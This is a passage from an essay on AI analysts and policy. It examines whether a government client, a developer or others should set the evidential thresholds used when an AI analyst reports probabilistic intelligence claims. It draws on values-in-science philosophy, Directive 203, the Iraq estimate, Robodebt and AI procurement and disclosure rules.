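The developer should be responsible for calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the claims it rates at 0.70 turn out to be true. Whether a model meets this standard is a question of fact, and all clients and affected people have an interest in it doing so. The developer should also prevent a client's instructions from changing the probability the model gives a claim, because that would count the client's wishes as evidence.

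A developer can also defend a rule about wording. The ministry's threshold of 0.20 might be sensible for starting an investigation, but a model that wrote "the port ships arms" at 0.40 would be stating as fact a claim that was probably false by its own estimate. Readers who didn't know the ministry's threshold would be misled. The developer could train the model to state only well-supported claims as fact and to attach a probability to anything weaker. This would keep part of John's high standard without his silence about everything below it. The ministry would lose very little, because it would still get the estimate of 0.40.

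That rule leaves open one threshold, which is how likely and how serious a claim must be to be included in a report. Someone has to set it, because no report can list every possibility with a probability of 0.03. The developer knows the least about the harm each omission would cause, and its client will usually want to set the threshold itself.

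## May the government client set the thresholds by itself?

A government has a straightforward argument for setting the threshold in its own reports:

1. Deciding which errors to risk is a policy choice.
2. Policy choices belong to the people who answer for them.
3. Ministers answer for them, while analysts don't.
4. So ministers should set the threshold, and analysts should apply it.

On this view the analyst works with delegated authority. In *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making". A minister who can't watch a foreign port himself has an analyst watch it for him, but he hasn't asked the analyst to decide which errors to risk.

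Steele argues that science advisers can't avoid value judgments. That leaves the question of whose values they should use, and it is hard to defend advisers who use their own. Smith, in *Science Policy Advising & Political Legitimacy*, explains that such advisers would bypass the democratic processes that make a policy legitimate. Stephen John wanted scientists to use a high standard in public, but according to *On Elephants and Octopuses* (2025), his model of policy advice leaves normative decisions to policymakers.

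### Users' values in climate services

In *Incorporating user values into climate services*, Parker and Lusk (2019) defend a similar idea for providers of climate information, whose clients include regional planners. They argue that a provider should find out which errors would hurt the client most and prioritize avoiding them.

*Political Legitimacy in the Democratic View* (Lusk 2020) illustrates this with Lake Mead, a reservoir on the Colorado River. A water manager wants projections of the lake's level to help plan the water supply. The provider has several rainfall models and no good reason to think that one is more accurate than the others. The manager would suffer far more from expecting too much water than from expecting too little, so the provider may use the model that projects the most frequent droughts instead of averaging them all.

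Under the proposal, the client's values may settle a choice only when it is unclear which option would be most accurate. The provider must disclose the part those values played and must refuse pernicious ones. An AI analyst following these rules could let a ministry's fear of missed shipments decide between two equally good ways of sorting customs forms, but it could not use a worse method because the ministry liked the results.

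Lusk takes seriously the objection that nobody elected the client. A climate service's client might be a company or a political party, whose values may differ from the public's. He replies that this does no harm when the results feed into an open debate. One group can argue for a deeper water intake using the driest projection, farmers can answer with an average of the models, and environmentalists can present the wettest projection. Each group's values are visible, and none has undue influence. If a representative body has already decided that researchers should plan for the worst, the provider must follow that decision whatever a particular client wants.

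This reply doesn't help the foreign ministry much. Its report is secret, and the people living around the port can't commission a rival report that uses their own threshold of 0.75. The officials see one analysis, which uses the ministry's values. A legislative committee with access to the report could ask for a second one, which would bring the case closer to Lusk's, but the residents would still not be involved.

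### Who answers for the errors?

The third premise of the client's argument is false of some governments. A minister in a military regime answers to generals, so the argument gives him no more right to set a threshold than the developer has. Because developers sell models in many countries, "the client decides" is a poor general rule for them.

In a democracy, voters and legislators can punish a minister for errors, but they punish some errors more than others. A missed arms shipment may turn up on a battlefield and cause a scandal, while mistaken sanctions on a small foreign port may never make the news. Suppose a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, which sets the evidential threshold at a probability of 0.20. If an official bears the full consequences of a miss but only a tenth of the consequences of a false alarm, the official's threshold falls to about 0.02. The official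 may sincerely believe that this lower threshold reflects the national interest.

The port's residents can't vote in the client's state, and it is hard to say which foreigners count as affected. Having a vote doesn't always help either. Smith, drawing on the philosopher Soazig Le Bihan, gives the example of the National Bison Range in Montana. The Qlispé people had built up a free-roaming herd of about 300 bison. From 1908 the government kept the herd in a fenced area on land taken illegally from their reservation, and officials with majority support dismissed the tribes' ability to manage it. The tribes have owned and managed the range only since 2022.

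A defender of the client could reply that governments lawfully harm foreigners in many ways without their consent. If the ministry may sanction the port without the residents' consent, the defender would argue, it shouldn't need their consent to set a threshold.

This is a good reply, but it overlooks the limits of the ministry's authority. A legislature that authorizes sanctions on ports that ship arms hasn't thereby authorized sanctions on ports that are 60 percent likely to be innocent. By choosing a threshold of 0.20, the ministry extends its own power, and the legislators may not notice.

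The second premise also gives the client less support than it seems to. Prosecutors answer for their decisions, but the law sets the standard of proof at trial, partly because prosecutors want to win. So even if setting a threshold is a policy choice, that choice may belong to the legislature or the courts instead of the officials who use the finding.

### Choosing the threshold to get the answer

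Ministers usually have some idea of what the evidence will show, so they can choose thresholds that produce the answers they want without tampering with any probability. A ministry that wants to sanction a rival's port, and expects the analyst to give the accusation against it a probability of about 0.40, can announce that misses are twice as bad as false alarms. That puts the threshold at 0.33, and the analyst asserts the claim. If the same accusation against an ally's port will probably come out at 0.70, the ministry can stress the damage that a false accusation does to an alliance and call false alarms three times as bad as misses. The threshold is then 0.75, and the analyst withholds the claim. Either ratio sounds reasonable when nobody compares it with the other.

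The obvious remedy is to fix thresholds in advance for a whole class of questions, much as researchers choose a significance level before they see their data. If the ministry must use one threshold for every port suspected of breaking an embargo, it can't clear its ally and still accuse its rival, because a threshold of 0.33 would also implicate the ally and one of 0.75 would also clear the rival.

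Fixing thresholds early is worth doing, but a determined client can get around it. The ministry could define the class a threshold covers as "ports in hostile states", or exploit what it knows about its own collection. If its satellites photograph rival ports every week and friendly ports twice a year, claims about friendly ports will seldom have much evidence behind them, and most claims that meet a uniform threshold of 0.50 will be about rival ports. Somebody outside the ministry would have to approve the classes and record any exceptions.

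A single threshold is also crude, because the same claim might lead to a few extra inspections or to a naval blockade. Separate thresholds for separate uses would help, provided that the client can't get a lower threshold for a blockade by calling it an inspection.

Setting the threshold early does not address the residents' main complaint, which is about whose losses count. If the ministry gives no weight to their jobs when it sets a threshold of 0.20, it will treat them unfairly every time it applies that threshold.

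### Directive 203

US intelligence agencies already have written standards for analysis. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, signed the current version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is his former office, which oversees the agencies. For likelihoods, analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
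|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale defines what the words mean but not when to act on them. A 0.40 probability that the port ships arms counts as "unlikely", yet the ministry would still want to go ahead. The residents' threshold of 0.75 falls within the range for "likely", so an official can't tell from that word alone whether the evidence meets it.

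The scale doesn't include "possible". In an old CIA survey, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible". The policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than the analysts. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, calls for a new scale that clients would find useful and analysts could apply.

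Other parts of the directive do cover how to weigh errors against each other, though without numbers. Analysts must present every judgment that would be useful to their customers, and must not avoid difficult ones to reduce the risk of being wrong. This requirement is hard to reconcile with a threshold as high as 0.95. Under the directive, analyzing alternatives is especially important when an unlikely event could have a large impact, so a serious claim can be worth including at a probability too low to justify including a trivial one.

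Analysts must also address issues relevant to their customers. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief objects that this requirement is listed only fifth among nine tradecraft standards, on page six of eight, and calls for closer dialogue between agencies and decision-makers.

The same directive says that analysis must not be "distorted by, nor shaped for, advocacy of a particular audience, agenda ...", and that judgments must not be influenced "by the force of preference for a particular policy". Would an AI analyst break these rules by using the ministry's view that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm?

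The ratio does reflect a view about policy, since an official who thought the embargo was pointless wouldn't choose 4. But if that were enough to breach the ban, analysts could hardly decide what to include, because they must judge what is useful to customers, which depends on what the customers stand to lose. The more sensible reading is that how bad a client considers each kind of error may affect which claims the analyst reports and how prominently, but never how probable it says they are. This is an interpretation, because the directive doesn't mention how bad different errors are.

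Choices the analyst makes before reaching a probability are harder. The estimate for the port was 0.55 if the analyst took the informant at face value and 0.25 if it left him out. If the evidence can't settle which is more accurate, Parker and Lusk's approach would seem to let the ministry's values decide, and the report would give 0.55. That looks a lot like shaping an assessment for an audience. Water managers may welcome a deliberately dry forecast, but the ban should prevent intelligence reports that are slanted toward the client's fears. The analyst can avoid the conflict by giving both figures and explaining that the difference depends on the informant. The directive already tells analysts to explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong.

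The 2007 version of the ban applied to assessments altered "with the intent of" supporting a policy, viewpoint or audience, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. The present wording drops the reference to intent, which suits AI better because training can slant a model without anybody meaning it to.

There is no public sign that the government rewrote these rules in 2025 or 2026. Earlier amendments dealt with an office for complaints about biased analysis and with annual training. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed Directive 203 in April 2026, with a notice that intelligence policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction". A July copy of the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* shows no newer version, but it also omits the earlier amendments, so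 it could be missing a later one too.

A client can also change how a standard is applied without changing its wording. In February 2026 the CIA's director ordered the retraction or "substantive revision" of 19 intelligence products, as Lyngaas (2026) reports in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*. The president's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds from the previous decade, and an internal review led by Michael Ellis agreed that they fell short on tradecraft and political independence.

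A former senior intelligence officer disagreed after reading the three reports that the agency published. Writing in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, he said the reports made clear judgments, cited evidence and did not advocate policy. He worried that analysts would learn from the retractions which conclusions are acceptable. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues more broadly that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching intelligence officers to stay silent. Curlee worked at the National Security Council under both Biden and Trump, and so writes as an insider, but one who takes a side in the dispute.

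Both sides claim to be defending impartiality, and three published reports can't show who is right about the other sixteen. Whoever is right, an analyst who expects trouble for reaching one kind of conclusion will demand more evidence before writing it. An AI analyst has no career to protect, which may make its thresholds steadier, but it also can't resign or complain to Congress when somebody changes its instructions.

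### The Iraq estimate

Directive 203 exists partly because of an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate in which US agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, while admitting that they had "little specific information" about it. After the invasion, inspectors found no such stockpile.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the agencies' major judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the evidence. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons.

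Much of this was factual error. A defector code-named Curveball made up the story behind almost 100 reports on mobile biological weapons facilities. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for uranium centrifuges, but the tubes were for rockets. If analysts misled in this way sincerely put the probability that Iraq had the weapons at 0.90, the claim would have passed the ministry's threshold, the residents' threshold and the equal-cost default. The analysts needed to check their sources better, and weighing errors differently wouldn't have helped.

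But the commission also found that analysts had in effect shifted the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. That resembles a very low threshold. The agencies had good reason to fear underestimating Iraq again, because after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors had discovered that its nuclear program was much more advanced than the agencies had believed.

It's hard to tell how much of the failure came from a low threshold and how much from inflated probabilities. The National Intelligence University (2024) counts the estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it. A reader who sees only a confident assertion can't tell whether the analysts thought the claim was nearly certain or thought it would be unforgivable to miss it if it were true. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring agencies to review how well their reports expressed uncertainty,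 and the first Directive 203 followed in 2007.

Neither inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts into changing their judgments on Iraqi weapons, though the commission thought the atmosphere had discouraged skepticism. Curlee is harsher, blaming the agencies for failing to challenge what the White House wanted to hear. These accounts are compatible, because analysts who know which error their client fears most can lower their own threshold without being ordered to.

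### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people who could vote. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and used simple automated data matching, not an AI analyst. The government took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared this average with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, the system could raise a debt unless the person proved otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

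A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. The annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The student truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits, but the system treats the A$1,000 as hidden income and demands money back.

In 2021 a Federal Court judge approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

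The legal error was to rely on an annual average when entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned of this problem in 2014. The factual error was to assume that people on benefits have steady incomes, when many of them do casual work. A minister couldn't have corrected either error by announcing that unpaid debts were worse than wrongful demands. The law didn't allow him to make that choice, and the average misstated the student's fortnightly earnings however much the minister valued the money.

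The scheme also set its evidential threshold too low. It billed people on the basis of a mismatch between tax records and reported income, which is a decent reason to ask someone a question but a poor reason to send a bill. The low threshold would have appealed to a department trying to save money, since the department gained when people paid and the recipients suffered most when a bill was wrong.

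Fixing the threshold in advance wouldn't have helped, because the scheme already applied one rule to everybody. Accountability was also slow, even though most of the victims were Australians who could vote, go to court and talk to newspapers. The scheme ran for four years, and the Royal Commission reported four years after it ended. People around a foreign port, who may never learn why the sanctions came, would have much less chance of a remedy.

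These cases suggest that a client's right to set a threshold should depend on what it will do with the finding. A ministry can reasonably decide for itself which ports to examine further, since it bears most of the cost. When it uses a finding to take away someone's income, a law or an outside body should set a minimum threshold that the ministry can't lower.

### Buying a model with the right values

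Clients can also influence thresholds through the terms on which they buy a model. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which restricts federal agencies to language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles".

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing a model if the agency cancels because the vendor broke the rules. The order lets the White House budget office make exceptions for national security systems, so it may not bind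 much intelligence work.

The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, followed in December 2025. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts and obtain basic documents from vendors, including the acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its training, and guidance for users. They must also give users a way to report answers that seem to break the principles.

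The truth-seeking principle gives a developer a reason to discourage the confident guessing that most tests reward, but it doesn't set a threshold for asserting a claim. A model that asserts the port's guilt at a probability of 0.40 with a caveat and one that makes no assertion until 0.75 could both count as acknowledging uncertainty.

The neutrality principle is more likely to shift power toward the client. Suppose a developer trained a model to give extra weight to the foreigners a false alarm would hurt. An agency that disliked the result could call that an ideological judgment. But if the agency instructed the model to ignore those foreigners, the exception for prompted judgments would seem to cover that instruction. Nobody has tested this reading in court, and "ideological" is vague enough that a cautious vendor might retrain a model to avoid an argument over who pays to remove it.

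Procurement could instead make the client's choices easier to check. A contract could require the vendor to audit the model's errors at several stated thresholds, and the agency to record its thresholds before the model receives any evidence. The Cipher Brief article on tradecraft recommends that analytic standards cover prompt tracing and the reasons for choosing a model. Such records would let an inspector see whether an official had told the analyst to be less strict about a particular port.

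## Is it enough to tell the client which value choices were made?

If an agency records its thresholds and its vendor audits the model, officials can find out which value choices shaped a report. Kevin Elliott counts such openness as one of three conditions under which values may properly influence science. In *A Tapestry of Values*, a reply to critics of his 2017 book of the same name, Elliott (2018) explains how the three conditions fit together.

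Transparency means scientists explain their data, methods and assumptions clearly enough for others to see which values influenced the work. Representativeness means those values follow widely recognized ethical principles or, where the principles are unsettled, the broad priorities of society. Engagement means scientists examine their value choices with the people who have an interest in the work or are affected by it.

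Elliott treats the conditions as "rules of thumb". None is strictly necessary, each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that scientists have handled values well. They also make up for one another's weaknesses. In a polarized society, scientists may find few widely shared priorities, so representativeness gives them little guidance. Engagement can then offer a fair way to handle the disagreement. But the outcome of engagement can depend on who takes part, and transparency gives people who think it went wrong a way to respond.

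He also accepts that transparency is sometimes enough by itself. A foreign ministry could claim that it is enough for its secret report on a port, because the only readers are officials who know exactly how the analyst weighed the errors. Whether the ministry is right depends on what disclosure lets people do.

### Opting out and backtracking

According to Elliott, a reader who learns of a value judgment she objects to can dismiss the finding, start a new study based on other values, or use the original data to work out what she would have concluded. Transparency so lets people "opt out" of science whose values they reject.

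The ministry can easily opt out of the model's default threshold. If the default excluded the claim about the port from the report, an official who sees the 0.40 estimate can put it back in.

McKaughan and Elliott (2013), in *Backtracking and the Ethics of Framing*, call what the reader does here "backtracking". Experts cannot avoid framing their findings, and a frame that helps people understand can also steer them. A reader backtracks by working back from the framed claim to facts that hardly anyone disputes and seeing how the frame relates to her own values. Experts can help by pointing out where a frame is weak, separating speculation from well-supported findings, and mentioning the main alternatives.

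A report might say that the port "is feeding the war". An official would need to trace that claim back to a 0.40 probability that military goods of some kind pass through, and trace that probability back to eleven photographs of crates, a stack of customs forms and one informant with a grudge. She could then reassess the photographs and forms using a stricter definition of arms.

A reader needs to know how much evidence the experts demanded. In *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, Elliott and Resnik (2014) discuss a heated dispute among scientists over a preliminary European Commission report on endocrine-disrupting chemicals, which can interfere with hormones. They argue that scientists who inform policymakers should be as open as possible about the values behind their standards of evidence.

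A list of every value judgment behind a report would overwhelm an official, just as hearing everything about her illness would overwhelm a patient. A sensible rule is to disclose the choices that could change what the official does.

Which value choices matter depends on who is reading. The ministry would act the same way however the analyst treated the informant's report, because the estimate for the port stays above the ministry's threshold even without it. The ministry should care much more about the definition of arms, because counting only finished weapons that the port authority knows about brings the estimate below that threshold. A legislative committee that thought both errors equally bad would care a great deal about the informant, because his report alone can raise the estimate above the committee's threshold of 0.50. If the analyst disclosed only the choices that mattered to the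 ministry, its client, the committee would not learn about the informant.

### The Global Burden of Disease study

In *Democratic Values*, Schroeder doubts that readers can usually trace the effect of a value choice. His main case is the Global Burden of Disease Study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease. The first of several "startling" observations in the summary of the researchers' 1996 report was that psychiatric conditions caused almost 11 percent of the world's disease burden, far more than traditional methods had suggested. Many others relied on this finding, and in 2012 the researchers were still proud of the attention it had brought to mental health.

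Two value choices produced much of that figure. The researchers discounted future losses, so a year of health lost decades from now counted for less than a year lost today. They also weighted by age, so a year lost in middle life counted for more than a year lost in infancy or old age. Without discounting and age-weighting, the psychiatric share falls from 10.5 percent to 5.6 percent.

A made-up example shows how discounting can do this. A child dies and loses 70 years of life. An adult develops depression and loses half her health for 20 years, which counts as 10 lost years, or a seventh of the child's loss. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the child's 70 years shrink to about 29, because most of them lie far in the future, while the adult's 10 shrink only to about 7.4. Her loss is now about a quarter of the child's. Age-weighting also increases the relative weight of depression,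 since it commonly affects people at the ages that are weighted more heavily.

Schroeder thinks both choices, which the study dropped in 2012, were defensible, and the researchers openly called them value judgments. But he objects that someone reading the headline would have taken it for a plain fact.

Schroeder accepts that disclosure works for simple choices. If a researcher counts non-consensual kissing as sexual assault, she can say so, and a reader who would classify it differently can probably see how the totals would change. But he identifies more than ten value choices that made a real difference to the burden study, and he thinks it would be virtually impossible for a non-expert to work out how they interact. The choices inside a price index or an average of climate models are hard to explain even one at a time.

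He argues that when people can't trace the effect of a value, telling them about it does little more than warn them, and often gives them a reason for distrust. Medical schools and journals have learned something similar about conflicts of interest. They often used to treat disclosure as sufficient, but knowing that a company paid the researcher doesn't help much in interpreting the study, so more of them now ban serious conflicts outright.

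McKaughan and Elliott think readers will frequently be able to backtrack, at least in the cases they consider, and Schroeder replies that in general it won't be feasible. The burden study gives some support to both. The researchers had calculated and published the shares without discounting and age-weighting, so they had already done the backtracking for those two choices. But they left the headline unqualified, and Schroeder believes he was the first to draw attention to this, some two decades later. The 5.6 was public the whole time, but it was hundreds of pages into a ten-volume report and would have been more useful next to the 10.5.

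In *Which Values Should Be Built Into Economic Measures?*, Schroeder calls a value choice "user-assessable" if readers can tell how the result would differ under another value, and "fixed" if they can't easily tell. Schroeder argues that economists have strong reason to build fixed values into their measures, rather than user-assessable ones. Readers can supply user-assessable values themselves, but they depend on somebody else to get the fixed ones right, and for those Schroeder would turn to the public's values. In the port report, the final threshold is user-assessable, because anyone who sees the 0.40 can compare it with their own number. The filter that discarded customs forms is fixed, because readers can't easily tell how a different filter would have changed the result unless somebody runs the filtering again.

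Elliott concedes that science involves too many value judgments for researchers to disclose them all, and that researchers probably don't recognize many of the judgments they make. He also admits that critics can't always reconstruct a result under their own values, and that a new study may cost too much. Engagement can help with the undisclosed judgments, because outsiders notice what researchers have missed. For results that can't be reconstructed, he relies on engagement and representativeness to steer scarce funding toward research with the most justifiable values.

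Disclosure can also do harm. Elliott's example is the US Environmental Protection Agency under the first Trump administration, which appeared to be excluding some studies from its decisions on the excuse that their data were not fully available. A minister who disliked a finding about an ally's port could similarly use the analyst's own list of judgment calls as an excuse to dismiss it.

A different worry is that transparency can hamper pluralism, in which different approaches flourish because they suit different questions. Van Bouwel (2021) argues this in *Are transparency and representativeness of values hampering scientific pluralism?*, based on transparency initiatives in political science. The same could happen in an intelligence agency. A standard disclosure form suits software that combines numbered items of evidence. A specialist who has read a country's newspapers for thirty years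 could not fill it in nearly as well, and managers who wanted complete forms might stop asking her. The agency would then lose an independent check on the software.

### What an AI analyst can rerun

An agency can quickly rerun an AI analyst on the same documents with a different definition of arms or a different treatment of the informant. Human analysts would have needed weeks to do this. The table below illustrates such reruns for the port, with two more invented estimates.

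| What counts as shipping arms | Informant's statements | Probability | Ministry (0.20) | Equal-cost default (0.50) | Residents (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any military goods | Taken at face value | 0.55 | Assert | Assert | Withhold |
| Any military goods | Given reduced weight | 0.40 | Assert | Withhold | Withhold |
| Any military goods | Left out | 0.25 | Assert | Withhold | Withhold |
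| Finished weapons, with the port's knowledge | Taken at face value | 0.25 | Assert | Withhold | Withhold |
| Finished weapons, with the port's knowledge | Given reduced weight | 0.15 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Finished weapons, with the port's knowledge | Left out | 0.08 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

On the narrow definition the informant does matter to the ministry, because the probability passes 0.20 only if the analyst believes him. Schroeder thinks non-experts can't work out interactions like this for themselves, but an official can see this one in the table.

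The table has only two choices besides the threshold. Ten choices with two options each would give 1,024 versions of the report, which software could produce but would be too many for anyone to read. The agency could have the software find the smallest changes that reverse the verdict and print only those. The agency would also have to run each version several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time and a shift of a few points might be due to chance.

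A minister who wants to sanction the port could also misuse the table, since it shows him which definition to pick. The agency could limit this by recording its definition and threshold in advance and using the alternative definitions only to check the result.

Rerunning the analysis can't show how the developer's choices in training affected it. If the developer's raters preferred confident prose, the agency can't retrain the model with more cautious raters to see how the port report would have come out. It is worth giving the same file to another company's model, but if one model estimates 0.40 and the other 0.55, the agency learns only that the models differ in some way. If they agree, they may share a bias, because both companies may have tuned their models to the same tests. The agency could also ask the model which values it applied, but the same training would shape its answer, so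 somebody would have to check it against the model's behavior.

Nyrup argues in *Opening the black box* that transparency alone won't solve the problem of values in AI systems. One difficulty is that developers can disclose only what they know. They can explain why they chose a target and what they gave up for it, which is useful when the choice was deliberate. But machine learning often picks up patterns nobody intended. One system for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant ones were more likely to have a ruler beside them in the photograph. The designers of another system used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need, which put Black patients at a disadvantage because they tended to have less money to spend on care than other equally ill patients. A full account of the designers' motives would probably have revealed neither problem.

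It would help the client more to know how often the analyst errs, in which direction, and who is harmed than to know which value choices were made. A government client could demand these figures without knowing anything about raters or reward models. But intelligence agencies would have few cases with known answers to test the analyst on, and their testers would also have to check for the right kinds of error. An agency that counted only missed shipments wouldn't notice that its analyst was too quick to accuse small ports with poor paperwork.

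Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that greater inductive risk demands more transparency about the inferences a model makes. Sullivan is writing about using opaque models to explain and understand phenomena, but the principle also suits intelligence work. An agency might accept an opaque model for choosing which ports to photograph but not for justifying sanctions.

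### Does disclosure cost trust?

Officials might resist disclosure for fear that people will trust an analyst less once they know it relies on value judgments. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this happens with human scientists. The participants, 494 Americans recruited online, saw a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, on whether the plastics chemical BPA harms people. Some versions included a statement that either economic growth or public health should be a top national priority, and others didn't mention values. The participants then rated Spence on several scales, including a 1-to-7 scale for trust.

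Trust was 0.89 points lower when Spence favored economic growth and 0.46 points lower when Spence favored public health than when the slide didn't mention values. In a second experiment, with 482 people, Spence recommended a policy instead of summing up the science. Trust was then 1.05 points lower when Spence favored growth, while favoring health made no statistically significant difference. Disclosure didn't significantly raise trust in any group in either experiment, even among people who shared Spence's values. In the first experiment, trust fell most, by 1.64 points, among people who put health first and saw a pro-growth Spence conclude that BPA was harmless. Trust usually didn't fall when Spence's conclusion went against the declared values, perhaps because nobody could suspect wishful thinking.

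Other researchers repeated the first experiment in October 2021 with 988 Americans and found a much smaller effect. Disclosure lowered Spence's trustworthiness rating by 0.12 points on a 7-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.04. When they analyzed the original data the same way, they got a loss of 0.52, well outside that interval. The two studies used different questionnaires, so the comparison is rough.

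Spence's conclusion mattered far more in the replication. Participants rated Spence about a point higher for finding BPA harmful than for finding it harmless. They also rated Spence about 0.6 points higher when the value Spence declared was public health rather than growth, and whether they shared that value made no clear difference. The sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, so it may not represent Americans in general.

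Newer research is more encouraging, but it concerns a different kind of disclosure. *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, a 2025 experiment with American adults, found that reading a medical scientist's first-person story about the values behind the scientist's work on an AI technology fostered trust in scientists. *Lessons learned*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, likewise says that science communicators can build trust by sharing stories about their personal values. But a scientist who explains why the work matters to her isn't admitting that her values affected the result, so these stories are a poor guide to what happens when an analyst discloses its threshold.

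The case for hiding value judgments to protect trust is therefore weak, although none of these experiments tested an AI analyst or the officials who would read its reports. Lower trust also isn't always bad. An official who trusts the port report less after learning how much it depends on one informant with a grudge understands the report better. Participants who trusted Spence less because they thought good science was free of values were mistaken, but hiding the value judgments would not correct their mistake.

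### Canada's register of AI systems

Some governments also tell the public which AI systems they use. In November 2025 Canada published its first federal AI register, covering 409 systems at 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all the entries to see what departments had disclosed.

The entries include each system's purpose, users, developer, capabilities, data sources and intended results. Departments use 86 percent of the systems internally, mostly for efficiency. In about a quarter of the entries, they didn't specify what data the system used. Das and colleagues list no field for error rates or for how sure a system must be before it flags a case.

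Many departments acknowledged uncertainty by calling a system a pilot or an experiment. Others stressed accuracy and reliability, even for tasks where mistakes are likely, and some mentioned no limitations. Departments rarely explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognize its failures.

One system uses computer vision to verify identity documents for Social Insurance Numbers, and its entry includes the phrase "when certain criteria are met". The criteria presumably include something like an evidential threshold, but an applicant can't learn from the phrase what it is. If the threshold is too strict, honest people with blurry scans will have trouble getting a number, and if it's too lax, forgers will get one. The border agency's entry for a system that screens low-value courier shipments mentions "probabilistic models for the risk scoring of packages". An importer can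 learn from this that the agency calculates a risk, but not how high the risk must be before an officer opens the box.

Das and colleagues conclude that registers like this one risk offering "visibility without contestability". They studied what departments wrote, so they can't show how the systems work in practice, and a system with a careless entry may still be well governed. Their coding was also interpretive, and they didn't calculate how closely the coders agreed. Canada separately requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems, so the register isn't the only safeguard. Still, the register mostly covers office tools that the government chose to publicize. A government would probably disclose less about an analyst that handled secret intelligence.

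### Who can use the disclosure?

Even a far better disclosure than Canada's could leave the public uninformed. Suppose the port analyst gives the ministry a complete and accurate account of every value choice, including those made in training, and shows what result each alternative would have produced. The officials would then know everything they need to decide well, but the people around the port would know nothing about these choices and, because the report is secret, might never learn that it exists.

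Even a leak wouldn't help the residents much. They could read the table, see that their own threshold of 0.75 would have kept the claim out, and lose their jobs anyway. Elliott's opt-out works for readers who can decline to rely on a finding, but the residents can't opt out of a finding that the ministry relies on. Besides knowing which value choices were made, they would need somebody who would hear their objection and could change the outcome. Toomey and Elliott's *From persuading science skeptics to promoting scientific empowerment* makes the related argument that science communication should aim at "scientific empowerment", which includes the agency to influence things, instead of at persuasion.

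The same is true of Schroeder's distinction, because whether a value is user-assessable depends on who the user is. An official with access to the analyst can assess the definition of arms by easily rerunning the analysis with a different one. The residents can't do this, so every choice in the report remains fixed for them.

Schroeder, in *An Ethical Framework for Presenting Scientific Results to Policy-Makers*, argues that scientists should promote informed decisions by policymakers, as clinicians should for patients. This is good guidance on what an analyst owes its client. But a patient who agrees to a risky operation mostly bears the risk herself, which is largely why her consent counts for so much. When the ministry accepts a 60 percent chance that the port is innocent, the residents bear most of the risk, and explaining that risk to the ministry doesn't justify imposing it on them.

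Disclosure may not even make the client think hard about the value choices. Schroeder points out that a reader who shares a scientist's values can reasonably accept the conclusions without understanding how those values affected them. If the analyst uses the ministry's own ratio of 4 to 1, officials can rely on the report without examining its value choices. The residents have as much reason to distrust it as they did before the disclosure.

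An elected government could reply that it acts for the public. A company's lawyer briefs the directors, not every shareholder, and the shareholders can replace directors who decide badly. In the same way, an analyst that informs ministers has informed the public's agents, and voters can remove a government that decides badly.

The reply is convincing in some cases. A flood agency has to decide how likely a flood must be before it orders an evacuation. The people who might evacuate unnecessarily are the same people who might otherwise drown. If the agency publishes its threshold and they dislike it, they can complain, write to the newspapers and vote against the government at the next election. They may not need any further say, so this could well be a case where, as Elliott allows, transparency is enough.

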